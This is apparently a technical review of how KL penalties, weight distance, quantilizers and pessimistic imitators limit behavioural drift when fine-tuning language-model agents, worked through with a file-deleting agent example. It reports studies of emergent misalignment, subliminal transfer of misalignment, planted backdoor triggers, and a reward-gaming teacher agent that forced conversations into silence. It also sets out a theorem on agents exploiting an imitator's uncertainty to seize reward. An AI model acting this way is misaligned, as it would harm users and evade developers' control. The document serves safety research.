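Training all the weights produced broad misalignment in only 0.3% of answers, less than the rank-1 adapter did, even though it moved the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general tendency toward bad behaviour that the model already has. They conclude from a further test with an L2-SP penalty that the update's rank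 structure explains the difference better than its size.

This pattern does not justify treating high-rank or full training as safe. It appeared only in the 32-billion-weight model. In the 14-billion and 7-billion versions, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Rank 32 gave 5.1% in this series and 3.4% in the paper's main comparison, so some of the difference between neighbouring ranks could be noise. The kind of data mattered more. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the bad medical advice dataset from Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, about 22% of answers were misaligned.

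*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model trained on bad behaviour in one subject would learn to behave badly in general. It found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A more efficient solution lowers the training loss by the same amount with a smaller change to the weights.

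A broad solution can need a smaller weight change than a narrow one. As an invented example, suppose a model has a feature that encourages harmful advice on any subject, and its activation is 10 on every request for advice. Another feature has an activation of 1, but only on medical questions. To raise the log-odds of bad medical advice by 2.3, training can change a weight on the first feature by 0.23 or a weight on the second by 2.3. An L2-SP penalty with λ = 1 would be 0.05 for the first change and 5.3 for the second, so it favours the change that makes the model's advice worse on every subject.

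In an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, members of the same team trained narrowly misaligned models, which gave bad medical advice but didn't give misaligned answers to general questions. To get this narrow result, they had to limit the models' behaviour on other subjects by penalising KL divergence.

### Distant weights, identical behaviour

A large distance between two networks' weights also doesn't necessarily mean that they behave differently. If two units in a hidden layer are swapped, along with all the weights into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function even though its weights have changed.

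Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 5 and −5, and the weights out of them are 1 and 2. Swapping the two hidden units changes these to −5 and 5, and 2 and 1. The Euclidean distance between the two versions is 14.2, almost twice the length of the original weight vector, but they give the same output for every input. A layer with 4,096 units can be ordered in more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ ways without changing the network's outputs.

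Many networks also allow rescaling. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the network's output. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both starting at 1, they become 1,000 and 0.001, a distance of about 999 from where they began.

These two networks behave identically until someone trains them further. Suppose both receive an input of 1, so both output 1, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0001 is taken to raise the output. In the original network, both weights rise to 1.0001 and the output becomes 1.0002. In the rescaled network, the gradient for the outgoing weight equals the incoming weight, 1,000, so the outgoing weight rises by 0.1 and the output jumps to about 101. Tests showing that two models behave the same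 are therefore weak evidence about what the same fine-tuning will do to each.

Distillation produces a less exact match in behaviour. A developer trains a new network, with its own random starting weights, to imitate an old one's outputs. If this succeeds, the two behave alike on the training inputs and probably on similar ones, but nothing in the procedure brings their weights together. The new network can even have a different number of layers, in which case the Euclidean distance between their weights is undefined. A swapped or rescaled network matches the original on every input, but developers have to test where a distilled copy still resembles the original.

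Researchers can correct for some of this by reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before measuring. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) used this correction in *The Butterfly Effect*, a study of how small disturbances affect training. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough for the two to end up with a large barrier between them. A barrier is the greatest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so it indicates whether averaging the networks would work. Barriers grew with weight distance in image models, but the researchers found no such relationship in language models.

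### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting weights also have an effect that comparing outputs on a few prompts would miss. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers gave a teacher a fondness for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls. Students trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned, even after the researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of misalignment.

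A short calculation explains why shared starting weights help. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + T, where T is the small change that gave it the trait, and let the student start at θ₀. Now train the student to match the teacher's outputs on number sequences, using squared error. For small changes, the difference between their outputs on input x is J(x)T. The student's first gradient step, with learning rate η, is therefore

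S = ηKT

where K is the average of JᵀJ over the number sequences. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

S · T = η TᵀKT = η E‖J(x)T‖² ≥ 0

The student moves toward the teacher in weight space unless T has no effect on the number sequences. Suppose T came from a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a measure of how rarely the model names owls as its favourite animal. Then T points directly down the slope of that loss, so any small step that has a positive overlap with T also lowers it, whatever the number sequences contain.

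If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides T. The slopes no longer correspond, so the calculation doesn't establish which way the trait will move. Even with shared starting weights, the calculation covers only one small step and doesn't establish how strong the transfer will be.

In Askin and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student both started from the same aligned model, which had 7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers compared three ways of training the student on harmless prompts. In the first, the student learned from text the teacher had written. In the second, it learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution for each next word or word fragment in that text. In the third, the student wrote its own text and the teacher scored only the words the student had chosen. Misalignment transferred in all three,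 most weakly in the first and about equally strongly in the other two.

The result for self-written text is the most worrying because the student never saw the teacher's writing, so nobody could have caught the problem by inspecting it. Changing the prompts, for instance to mathematics problems, altered how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. Checking the student's behaviour on the training prompts would miss it, since those prompts leave little room for misbehaviour.

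### Which distance predicts forgetting

These examples show what can happen, but how well weight distance tracks behaviour in ordinary training has to be measured. Researchers have mostly done this by studying forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning.

In an early comparison, Benjamin and colleagues measured the distances between image classifiers' weights and between their outputs at different points in training. The ratio of output distance to weight distance fell during training and levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The same weight distance therefore corresponded to a larger change in behaviour early in training than late.

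Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well many measures track forgetting on one small task. They trained a three-layer network on clothing images and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Forgetting was the accuracy it lost on clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so networks could reach the same score with very different output probabilities. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve relating it to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

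| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original policy first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned policy first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Euclidean distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

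The three best predictors all compare output probabilities. But Euclidean distance between the same probabilities did slightly worse than two of the weight measures, so comparing behaviour helps only with a suitable measure. KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than the Fisher measure did, even though the researchers measured KL divergence only on the new task and computed the Fisher information on the old task, where the forgetting took place.

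Another experiment makes coincidence less likely. The researchers found the labels that would let the network reach perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, then trained it on them with ordinary supervised learning. This network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which forgot the least of the other methods.

In language models with 3 billion weights, R² was 0.71. The authors attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They also say they don't know why a change in outputs on one task should reveal damage to another.

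Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general-knowledge or arithmetic tasks, then tested them on the other tasks and two safety datasets. They agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training on another model's answers. For example, after training on general knowledge, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 38.5 percentage points with supervised training and rose by 0.2 with reinforcement learning. Both groups think this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current outputs.

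But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation, though this figure isn't directly comparable with an R² from a quadratic curve. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks with very different divergences (0.4 to 48 for general knowledge, 35 to 1,255 for arithmetic), which may have weakened the correlation.

Comparing methods within each task removes that problem, but the results are still mixed. In all six combinations of model and task for which Chen and colleagues list divergences, reinforcement learning produced both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But of two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases.

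On the evidence so far, weight distance predicts forgetting less well than KL divergence on the new task does, but the direct comparison comes from one small network. KL divergence is still too unreliable to serve as a single safety threshold. One Qwen model lost 14 points of accuracy on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0, while a Llama model lost nothing at 70.6. Both studies also measured forgetting as a drop in average accuracy, which would barely change if the probability of deleting a file rose from 0.0001 to 0.001.

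## Keeping behaviour near a reference policy

Because weight distance predicts behaviour unreliably, many developers limit the change in behaviour directly and let the weights move as far as they need to. The most common method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

Here x is the input, y is the output and r(x, y) is the reward. For an agent, x includes everything that has happened so far in the run. The reference policy π₀ usually stays fixed. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which already follows requests before reinforcement learning begins.

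The penalty applies to output probabilities and has no term for the weights or for the effects of an output once a program carries it out. Both averages cover only training-set inputs and the histories the policy produces during training, so behaviour on any other input has no direct effect on the penalty.

For one choice by the file-cleaning agent, the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats

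With β = 0.1, the penalty for making deletion ten times as likely is only 0.00014 units of reward per choice, although the divergence adds up over the run. Even a hard limit of 0.01 nats of divergence per choice would allow a deletion probability of about 0.0038, 38 times the original.

Developers can't compute this sum over every possible output of a language model, so they usually sample outputs from the current policy and average the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as Lambert describes. In the example, each sampled deletion contributes 2.3 to the total and each archived file contributes −0.0009. A batch of 100 choices has about a 90% chance of containing no deletions, and the estimated divergence is then slightly below zero. A small sample can therefore miss a tenfold increase in a rare action.

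### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's outputs, so the two terms combine into one:

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on π, that quantity is the KL divergence between π and the following policy:

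π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. That divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. An output the reference never produces keeps a probability of zero. If deleting a file earns Δ more reward than archiving it, the odds of deletion rise by a factor of e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.23 multiplies the odds by ten, as in the worked example. An advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000, and the optimal policy then deletes 69% of files. We therefore can't infer much about the final policy from β without also knowing the differences in reward.

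### What each order of the divergence punishes

Suppose the original agent asks the user for confirmation half the time, and after retraining it asks one time in a million. The penalty above, which puts the trained policy first in the divergence, is only about 0.69 nats. With the reference policy first, the divergence is 6.2 nats.

Now suppose that the original agent changes file permissions one time in a million, and the retrained agent does so half the time. The two values swap, so the divergence is 6.2 nats with the trained policy first and 0.69 nats with the reference first.

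The usual penalty thus strongly discourages new behaviour but does much less to preserve existing good behaviour. A developer who relies on the agent asking for confirmation needs another way to preserve those requests, such as including them in the reward.

Researchers who train models to reason often see the first of these properties as a defect. *SAGE* (2026) argues that this order of the divergence, called reverse KL, leaves rare but correct lines of reasoning effectively inaccessible. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes the other order, forward KL, to let training find high-reward outputs that the original model rarely produced. Forward KL could help with a hard proof, but it would also weaken the resistance to rare harmful actions.

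Either order can also hide where in an output the change occurs. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models whose reward depends on whether their final answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. A separate penalty applies to each token (a word or word fragment). Changing only the answer incurs far fewer penalties than changing the whole chain of reasoning, so training favours altering the answer and leaving the reasoning alone.

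An agent's decisive command can be just as short. If the file-cleaning agent writes 500 tokens of unchanged reasoning and then deletes with probability 0.5 instead of 0.0001, its divergence from the reference policy averages only 0.008 nats per token.

### Step limits, old data and quantilizers

People often group other methods with the KL penalty, although they limit different things. PPO, for example, compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of training data. For each sampled action, let ρ be the likelihood ratio between those two policies, and let A be the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

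min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest permitted value. Once a good action has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. The next batch starts from the new policy, and the range moves with it. With ε = 0.2, thirteen successive increases of 20% make an action more than ten times as likely. Fifty would raise the probability of deletion from 0.0001 to about 0.91.

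Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence of each update but still allow the same kind of drift. Suppose the policy's output is a normal distribution with variance 1. If each of 100 updates shifts the mean in the same direction and has a divergence of 0.01 nats, the final policy is 100 nats from the first. The steps sum to only 1 nat, but the total is larger because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means.

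Clipping may have no effect in language-model training. Lambert explains that teams often take only one gradient step per batch, so the policy has not yet moved away from the one that generated the data. The Tülu 3 recipe used four updates per batch for its smaller models and one for its largest, while DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, used 16. Even a KL penalty permits drift if the team periodically replaces the reference with a newer checkpoint.

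Distillation can preserve old behaviour by training the model to match its earlier version's output probabilities on chosen prompts. The loss is usually a KL divergence with the earlier version as the first argument, which discourages the model from dropping old behaviours on those prompts.

Replay mixes old training data into the new run. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, it added a reward for assigning high probability to documents from the original training data. Lambert notes that this was meant to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. Replay keeps the model's predictions close to the text in those documents, so it doesn't directly protect useful habits of the old model that the documents don't illustrate.

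A quantilizer instead chooses among the reference policy's own outputs. It ranks them by reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities:

π_q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) / q for outputs in the best fraction, and 0 for the rest

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes quantilization, which Taylor investigated in 2016, as closely related to KL regularisation. If a quantilizer's reward cut-off falls among outputs with equal reward, it keeps only part of their probability.

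Suppose a quantilizer has q set to 0.1 and the reward favours deletion. All of the original agent's deletions fall in the highest-reward tenth of its outputs, so their probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the same as in the retrained agent. A larger reward for deletion would not raise it further, whereas under the KL penalty a reward advantage of 1 raised it to 69%. A quantilizer cannot make any output more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original agent, and this limit also makes it possible to bound the expected harm.

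### Reasoning recipes without the penalty

Several recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, OpenReasonerZero and Skywork OR-1, among others, and gives two reasons. First, longer training runs leave more room for exploration, which the penalty restrains. Second, these models train mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards from these checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model's scores. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some researchers consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

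The mathematics in that paper nevertheless suggests that even a very small penalty can be useful. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then as β approaches zero the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one is closest to the reference. If the reference is right 30% of the time, each correct output becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats.

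With β set to zero, every policy that is always correct gets the same reward, including one that reasons in a mixture of languages. Some developers deal with such problems separately. Magistral, for instance, was trained without a KL penalty but was rewarded for keeping to one language.

The penalty may reduce accuracy only slightly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. They averaged three runs but tested on only 100 problems, so the gap is weak evidence that the penalty lowers accuracy.

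Omitting the penalty doesn't necessarily cause large drift, since reinforcement learning already tends to change behaviour less than supervised training on another model's answers. Nor does the penalty guarantee stability. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training with five recipes, two of which penalised divergence from a reference. They prove, for a simplified model with fixed rewards, that the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one problem-solving strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β, which is consistent with the exponential formula above.

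The case for dropping the penalty is strongest where developers want only a correct answer. A program can measure exactly how much disk space the file-cleaning agent frees, but that measurement doesn't include whether anyone needed the files. Because the reward is incomplete, even though it is easy to verify, an agent like this needs a reference policy more than a model that solves equations does.

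### Inputs outside the comparison

A model might behave exactly like the reference unless a filename contains a particular string, in which case it always deletes the file. If the reference deletes such files with probability 0.0001, the divergence on those inputs is ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats. But if the string never appears in the comparison data, the measured divergence is zero.

People can plant such triggers by training a model on examples that contain them. Hubinger and others, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that planted triggers can survive later safety training. A KL penalty doesn't help if the reference policy already contains the trigger. When the trigger appears in the training data, the penalty even discourages the model from unlearning the bad response.

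The choice of comparison inputs also affects what a model can learn. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of bad legal, medical or security advice. They tried several ways to prevent emergent misalignment, including a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same training examples, and a feature-distance penalty, which keeps the model's internal activations near their original values.

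They also mixed harmless examples into the training data, increasing its size by 5%. In one version, they chose these examples at random. In the other, they chose examples that misaligned models considered much less probable than an aligned model did, and removed refusals. The misaligned models used for this selection had been trained on subjects other than the one being tested. The table shows the percentage of answers to general questions that another language model judged to be misaligned.

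| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Feature-distance penalty | Random harmless data | Selected harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case, while the feature-distance penalty had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the KL penalty and the selected data may be noise.

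The KL penalty also made the model learn less from its training examples. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether each defence still let a model learn the narrow behaviour in a customer's data. After training on medical data, the share of misaligned answers to medical questions was 51.7% without a defence, 35.8% with the penalty and 52.4% with selected harmless data. For code, the corresponding figures were 51.6%, 25.7% and 52.8%.

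The KL penalty did have one clear advantage in keeping answers coherent. Without a defence, 11% to 23% of answers to general questions were incoherent. This fell to at most 2.3% with the KL penalty, but was still 11% to 15% with selected harmless data.

The effect on harmless tasks varied. The researchers created algebra exercises that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so a plus sign might stand for a different operation. On the three versions with changed meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% to 37.7% accuracy. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. Neither the feature-distance penalty nor the harmless data caused a similar failure.

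But the KL penalty didn't prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, another task at which it initially scored zero. It reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, and the penalty also raised scores when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds. Learning Faroese may conflict less with the reference because the original model is very confident about the ordinary meaning of a plus sign but much less certain about Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would impede real-world tasks.

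Applying the KL penalty to other subjects instead can still let a model learn the narrow behaviour, as happened with the models that learned to give bad advice only about medicine. The penalty's protection can also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and others that misalignment spreads to other subjects again after a little more training without the penalty.

### When the reference is an imitation

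Developers often trust human experts rather than an existing model, so the reference is a model trained to imitate those experts. The penalty then depends on how that model behaves in situations that the experts' examples don't cover.

A policy trained to imitate experts can be too confident in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations. Each network predicted a normal distribution over actions, and the variance shrank toward zero away from the demonstrations, even though the predictions there were poor.

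If the robot's policy and the reference both have standard deviation σ, and their average actions differ by d, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). With d = 0.1, it is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. An overconfident reference therefore pulls the robot hard toward a bad action where the reference lacks data. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a Gaussian process as the reference, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and performance improved on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

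Cohen and colleagues examine the opposite problem, in which the imitation is too open-minded. Write π_H for the policy of a trusted person and π₀ for its imitation. For any small positive number ε, it is possible that

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε and KL(π_H‖π₀) ≤ ε, while KL(π‖π_H) = ∞

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose an administrator never deletes files permanently, but an imitation trained on a finite record of her work gives deletion a probability of 0.0001. The divergence of her policy from the imitation is 0.0001 nats. A retrained agent that deletes with probability 0.001 has a divergence of 0.0014 nats from the imitation, but its divergence from the administrator is infinite because it sometimes deletes files permanently and she never does.

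Imitation training can typically make only KL(π_H‖π₀) small, because its examples come from the person. It therefore penalizes the model for giving low probability to things she did, but penalizes it much less for giving some probability to things she would never do.

### Exploiting an imitator's uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this remaining uncertainty. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives those with shorter programs more initial weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

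For any program that fits the person's behaviour so far, and any event that has never happened, there is a second program that behaves exactly like the first until the event occurs and then switches to maximising reward. Both programs have made identical predictions about all the data, so their relative weights still depend only on their lengths.

Let Δ be the number of extra bits in the second program. These bits describe the event, the reward function and the search for a high-reward policy. When the event occurs, the imitator still gives a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to programs that now maximise reward. An agent that adopts this policy therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most

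Δ ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats

for the whole of its remaining run. If the change takes 20 extra bits, the limit is 13.9 nats, even if the person would never act that way. The result is worrying when the reward is wrong in such a way that near-maximal reward requires harmful actions, such as taking control of the reward signal.

More examples of the person's behaviour help surprisingly little. A simple event is no longer new once it is in the record, but other simple events keep occurring for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound, so a safe KL limit can rise only extremely slowly as the data grow.

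Switching to total variation distance would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person. A total variation limit of 0.01 would allow the probability of deletion to rise from 0.0001 to 0.0101 in one choice by the file-cleaning agent. KL divergence at least gives an infinite penalty to actions that the reference never takes.

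### The teacher that stopped talking

To look for a similar effect in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune. When β was low, the penalty no longer constrained the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and when β was high enough to prevent this, the agent failed to learn. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total divergence in each 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, which they set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

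With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once both were silent, staying silent required little further divergence. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not reliably keep the conversation silent, but it used almost all its budget trying and had moderate success.

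Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

The size of the budget suggests that the agent moved farther from human teachers than from Mixtral. A behaviour that the agent always follows uses 10 nats of the budget only if the reference produces it in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers in the training data would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They did not measure how often real teachers do this, so their argument rests on plausibility.

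The researchers caution that the experiment gives the theorem only limited support. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training process were too weak to reproduce the predicted failure fully. The teacher's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's assumption that policies with near-maximal reward have short descriptions. It did show an agent using a modest KL budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The researchers call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

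### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, with the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It keeps a set of plausible models of the person being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose three plausible models of the administrator assign probabilities of 0, 0.0001 and 0.1 to deleting the file, and the remaining probability to archiving it. The lowest probability across the models is 0 for deletion and 0.9 for archiving. The imitator therefore archives with probability 0.9, never deletes, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

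If the set includes the person's true policy, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent then diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. According to the theory, the true policy is highly likely to stay in the set if the developers choose a sufficiently cautious threshold for excluding models. The theory also predicts that requests for help will become rare over time.

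But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the collection might omit an important possibility. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent an agent from finding better methods than people use. The agent also can't always act alone, so a file-cleaning agent that runs overnight would sometimes have to leave a file untouched until the administrator arrives.

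## How similar behaviour limits differences in outcome

The divergence of 0.0014 nats between the two versions of the file-cleaning agent is for a single choice, but the disk's owner cares about a whole run of 1,000 choices, and above all about whether any file is permanently lost. If both versions work in the same environment, the divergence at each choice limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between them.

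### From one choice to a whole run

Both policies face the same environment, so its factors in the trajectory formula cancel when we divide one trajectory probability by the other:

p_π(τ) / p_π₀(τ) = ∏ π(a_t | s_t) / π₀(a_t | s_t)

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per step. Averaging it over the trajectories that π produces gives the KL divergence of whole runs:

KL(p_π ‖ p_π₀) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π₀(·|s_t) ) ], with s_t drawn from runs of π

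The divergence of a run is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. When the retrained policy is the first argument of the divergence, this expectation covers the situations that the retrained agent reaches, including any that the original never encountered in practice.

The file-cleaning agent's choices are all alike, so its total divergence is 1,000 × 0.0014 = 1.40 nats. Cohen and colleagues advise developers who fine-tune language models to think about this total instead of the divergence per token, because a small divergence per step can add up to a large one over a run.

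### From runs to outcomes

An outcome is anything we can work out from the trajectory, such as the final state of the disk or the answer to "did the agent delete anything?" Many trajectories lead to the same outcome. Write P and Q for the retrained and original agents' probabilities, and o for the outcome. The trajectory's divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(P(τ) ‖ Q(τ)) = KL(P(o) ‖ Q(o)) + E[ KL( P(τ|o) ‖ Q(τ|o) ) ]

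The last term measures how differently the two agents arrive at the same outcome. It can't be negative, so the outcomes never diverge more than the trajectories do, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The inequality also covers later consequences, such as whether someone needs a deleted file next month, provided the policy affects them only through what happened during the run. The same reasoning applies to the occupancy measures that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare, since picking a random step from a trajectory gives a sample from the occupancy measure.

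For the file-cleaning agent, whether a run deletes anything accounts for 0.87 of the 1.40 nats. The other 0.54 comes from how many files are deleted in runs that delete at least one.

Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on probabilities. For any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

To prove it, note that data processing lets us replace the full distributions with two outcomes, A or not A. Let p and q be the probabilities of A. We then need to show that the divergence between these two-outcome distributions is at least 2(p − q)². Hold p fixed and vary q. The divergence minus 2(p − q)² has the slope

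(q − p) · ( 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4 )

Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and then rises, so it is never negative.

### The chance of losing a file

The probability that the original agent deletes nothing during a run is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. For the retrained agent, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. Retraining thus raises the chance of at least one permanent deletion from 9.5% to 63%, an increase of 54 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the increase could be at most √(1.40/2), or 84 points.

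Part of the gap comes from the order in which the divergence compares the two policies. The size of the difference between P(A) and Q(A) is the same in either order, so both divergences give a valid limit, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for a related guarantee on language models. With the original policy first, the total divergence is only 0.67 nats, and the permitted increase falls to 58 percentage points.

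A developer who knows the original probability can also skip Pinsker's inequality and solve for p in

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ 1.40

With q at 9.5%, this caps p at about 80%, whereas adding 84 points to 9.5% would allow 93%.

A simpler limit is tighter for short runs. The total variation distance between two runs is at most the sum of the distances at each choice, and here each of those is 0.0009. Over 100 choices, this limits the change to 9 points, close to the true 8.5, while Pinsker's inequality with the retrained policy first gives a limit of 26. Pinsker's limit grows only with the square root of the number of choices, so it becomes the tighter of the two after about 870 choices.

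Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing, because it allows an outcome's probability to change by 100 percentage points. The file-cleaning agent passes that level after about 1,430 choices. The 10- and 20-nat budgets in Cohen and colleagues' teaching experiment were far above it.

### Rare disasters

A limit on KL divergence protects poorly against events that the reference policy almost never causes. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million per run under the reference policy, and the limit on total divergence is 1.40 nats. With q = 0.000001, the inequality above lets the new probability reach about 13%. A policy can reach it by acting like the reference policy in 87% of runs and steering toward the disaster in the rest.

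Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a convenient approximation. Raising an event from a very small probability q to a frequency α, which is itself small, produces a divergence of about

α ln(α/q)

The formula depends on the event's rarity only through the logarithm of its probability. In one of their experiments, they searched for text that a reward model would score highly and found a sequence to which the chat model Llama 2 gave a probability of about e^(−1340). Producing it in 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats, but by the same formula, a policy with a budget of 1.40 nats could still produce it about once in a thousand responses.

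A limit on the likelihood ratio of whole trajectories is much stricter. Suppose no trajectory may become more than e^1.40, or about 4.1, times as likely. Every event is a set of trajectories, so no event can become more than 4.1 times as likely, and the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most about four in a million. The limit also keeps the KL divergence at or below 1.40 nats, because the divergence is an average of log likelihood ratios, none of which exceeds 1.40.

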